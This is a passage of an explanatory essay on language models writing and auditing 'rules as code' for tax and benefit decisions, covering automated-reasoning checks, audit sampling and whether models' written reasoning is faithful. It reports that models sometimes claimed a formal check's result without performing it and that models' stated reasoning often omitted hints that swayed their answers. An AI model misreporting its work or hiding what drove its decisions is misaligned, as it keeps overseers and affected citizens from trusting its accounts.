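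Language models can also write the rules for people to check. Governments in several countries have experimented with "rules as code", in which lawyers, policy staff and programmers write a policy and its program together. *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022) points out that the program becomes the policy most citizens experience. Writing the program by hand is expensive. Direct File, the American tax tool, took more than two years and $16 million to build.

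In an early trial, Georgetown University tested GPT-4o and two chatbots on food assistance and Medicaid rules from seven American states (set-up described in Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute, *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, 2025). Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that the models converted policy into code better when the prompts were detailed and the policy was simple. The researchers concluded that people must review the results.

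Models have since improved greatly. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code, with a separate function for each box on a form. The researchers ran the code on sample returns with known answers, and the models rewrote any function that gave a wrong value. The researchers then tested the finished program on returns that accountants had written and the models had not been given.

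GPT-6's first draft for the 2025 tax year got 95% of these returns right, and the repaired version got 100%. When GPT-6 filled in returns itself, with web search, it got 66% right. Judging by the percentages, the two tests seem to have used slightly different numbers of returns, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than GPT-6, with 53% right on its first draft and 95% on its best repaired version.

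The test returns exercised only about 73% of the program's branches, so a perfect score does not prove that every rule is right. An error in any untested branch would have gone unnoticed. McDermott had the same difficulty with R1's test orders.

Han and colleagues therefore tried a stronger check on 50 randomly chosen functions from Claude Opus 5.5's program. For each function, a coding agent tried to prove mathematically that it always gave the same result as a human-written version, or to find an input on which the two differed. It proved 43 equivalent. In six of the other seven, the model had made a mistake. In the seventh, the mistake was in the human version, which allowed some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of $200,000. This check covers every possible input, but it requires a second version of the rules.

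Tax forms are also easier to translate than statutes because officials have already turned the law into arithmetic. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous policy language can lead a model to write incomplete or incorrect rules. In an example from *FCP* (2026), the instructions for a gift card reject any payment that would take the card over its $500 limit, but do not specify whether a $5 bonus counts towards the limit. Independent translations into logic agreed on the wrong reading. The same thing happened in two other tasks, each time over a phrase already flagged as ambiguous. It is therefore more useful for a lawyer to review those phrases than to compare more translations.

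*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes another check, in which a model turns the rules back into prose and then into rules again, and a solver compares the two sets of rules. This catches meaning lost in translation, but not a misreading that the model states clearly and translates faithfully both ways.

### Automated-reasoning checks on sale

Amazon Web Services sells a related product that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policies. The customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and the software extracts rules from it, linking each one to the sentence it came from. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the answer into logic and a solver tests it against the rules.

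AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers. No independent test of that figure seems to exist. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, cautions that the result depends on the translation into logic and covers only what the policy's variables capture. For example, the check might approve a student's claim to a later deadline based on a fake doctor's note if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

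Independent research on similar methods gives less impressive results. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if a statement followed from a confidentiality agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time alone and 75% when it translated the text and a solver decided the answer. With the same change, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 68% to 45%, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer. The paper identifies the translation as the main weakness. The solver also could not reach conclusions that a lawyer would accept when they depended on an assumption the contract left unstated.

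All five models sometimes reported the result of a formal check without doing the reasoning. An auditor should therefore take the trace from the engine's log, never from a model's description of it.

### What an auditor can still inspect

In a combined system the rules stay readable, and an auditor can still check them for gaps and contradictions. For example, an accountant checked all 3,142 tax rules in DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a project at Columbia University. Each rule sets one field on a form and cites an official source. Unlike the rule engine, the language model may produce a different result when it is rerun, so the system has to save the facts it used to reach each decision.

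An auditor has to test the reading step on a random sample, because no one can check it by looking at the model's internal numbers. A reviewer reads each sampled document without seeing the model's answers, records the facts, and then compares them with those answers. If 300 readings of a field contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show that a field meets the 99.83% standard, the auditor would need about 1,800 readings without an error.

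The agency has to sample each kind of document separately, because good results on typed forms can hide poor results on handwritten letters. It also needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the form. Between tests, it can graph how often each value appears, as hospitals do with their alerts. If the share of families recorded as receiving income support suddenly halves, someone should check the letters.

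### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

A language model that decides without rules can also explain its decisions, often more fluently than a rule engine. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text may leave out what influenced the answer, so an auditor can't rely on it as a trace of how the model decided.

Researchers have tested whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question that suggests one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and its reasoning ought to mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Those models are now old, and *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews later work, notes that models trained to reason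 at length are more faithful than others, though they can still omit key factors.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. A long tax calculation is a likely example, but a judgement about whether a claimant seems honest is not, because the model could make the judgement first and write the reasons afterwards.

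An auditor can test a particular explanation as *Position* (2026) describes, by changing the factor that the explanation presents as decisive. Suppose a language model refuses Maya's pass and gives distance as the reason. The auditor changes 1.4 miles to 2.6 in the letter and runs the case again. If the result is still a refusal, distance was not the whole reason. If the result changes as expected, that supports the explanation for this letter, but the result for another letter may depend on a different factor. The same rerun on a rule engine shows exactly which condition changed the result.

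This difference also matters legally, because American lenders must disclose the actual reason for refusing credit. An explanation that a model writes afterwards may be plausible without giving that reason.

### Letting the model decide alone

The case for dropping the rules has become stronger as models have improved. In July 2025, the best models in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) got fewer than a third of tax returns right. One of them used the wrong federal poverty level, which a rule engine would have taken from a table. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 got about two thirds right on a newer version of the test.

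DAPLab gave models a harder task, closer to an accountant's job. Each model received some of a taxpayer's facts and had to ask for the rest, and a simulated taxpayer answered only the question asked. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at completing whole returns, getting every checked field right in 64% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right most often, in 82% of attempts. These results are impressive for a model working alone, but no tax agency could accept them without review.

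GPT-6 did much better when it wrote a program than when it filled in returns itself. So for rules that are fixed and mostly arithmetic, it makes more sense to have a strong model write the program once and have people test it than to have the model work out every case. The program is also cheaper to run and gives the same answer to two families with the same facts.

Letting a model decide alone makes more sense when a case depends on something that no rule mentions. A model that read a letter about a girl who spends half of each week with each parent could notice that one distance was not enough. A model advising on McCarthy's cholera patient would very probably mention fluids. But a model that can depart from the rules may do so for good or bad reasons, and its explanation may not reveal which.

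A bus-pass office could get much of the benefit by letting the model refer unusual letters to a clerk but not change the engine's result. If the model missed the girl with two homes, she would get the same answer as under the rules alone. If it referred an ordinary letter, the clerk would lose a few minutes.
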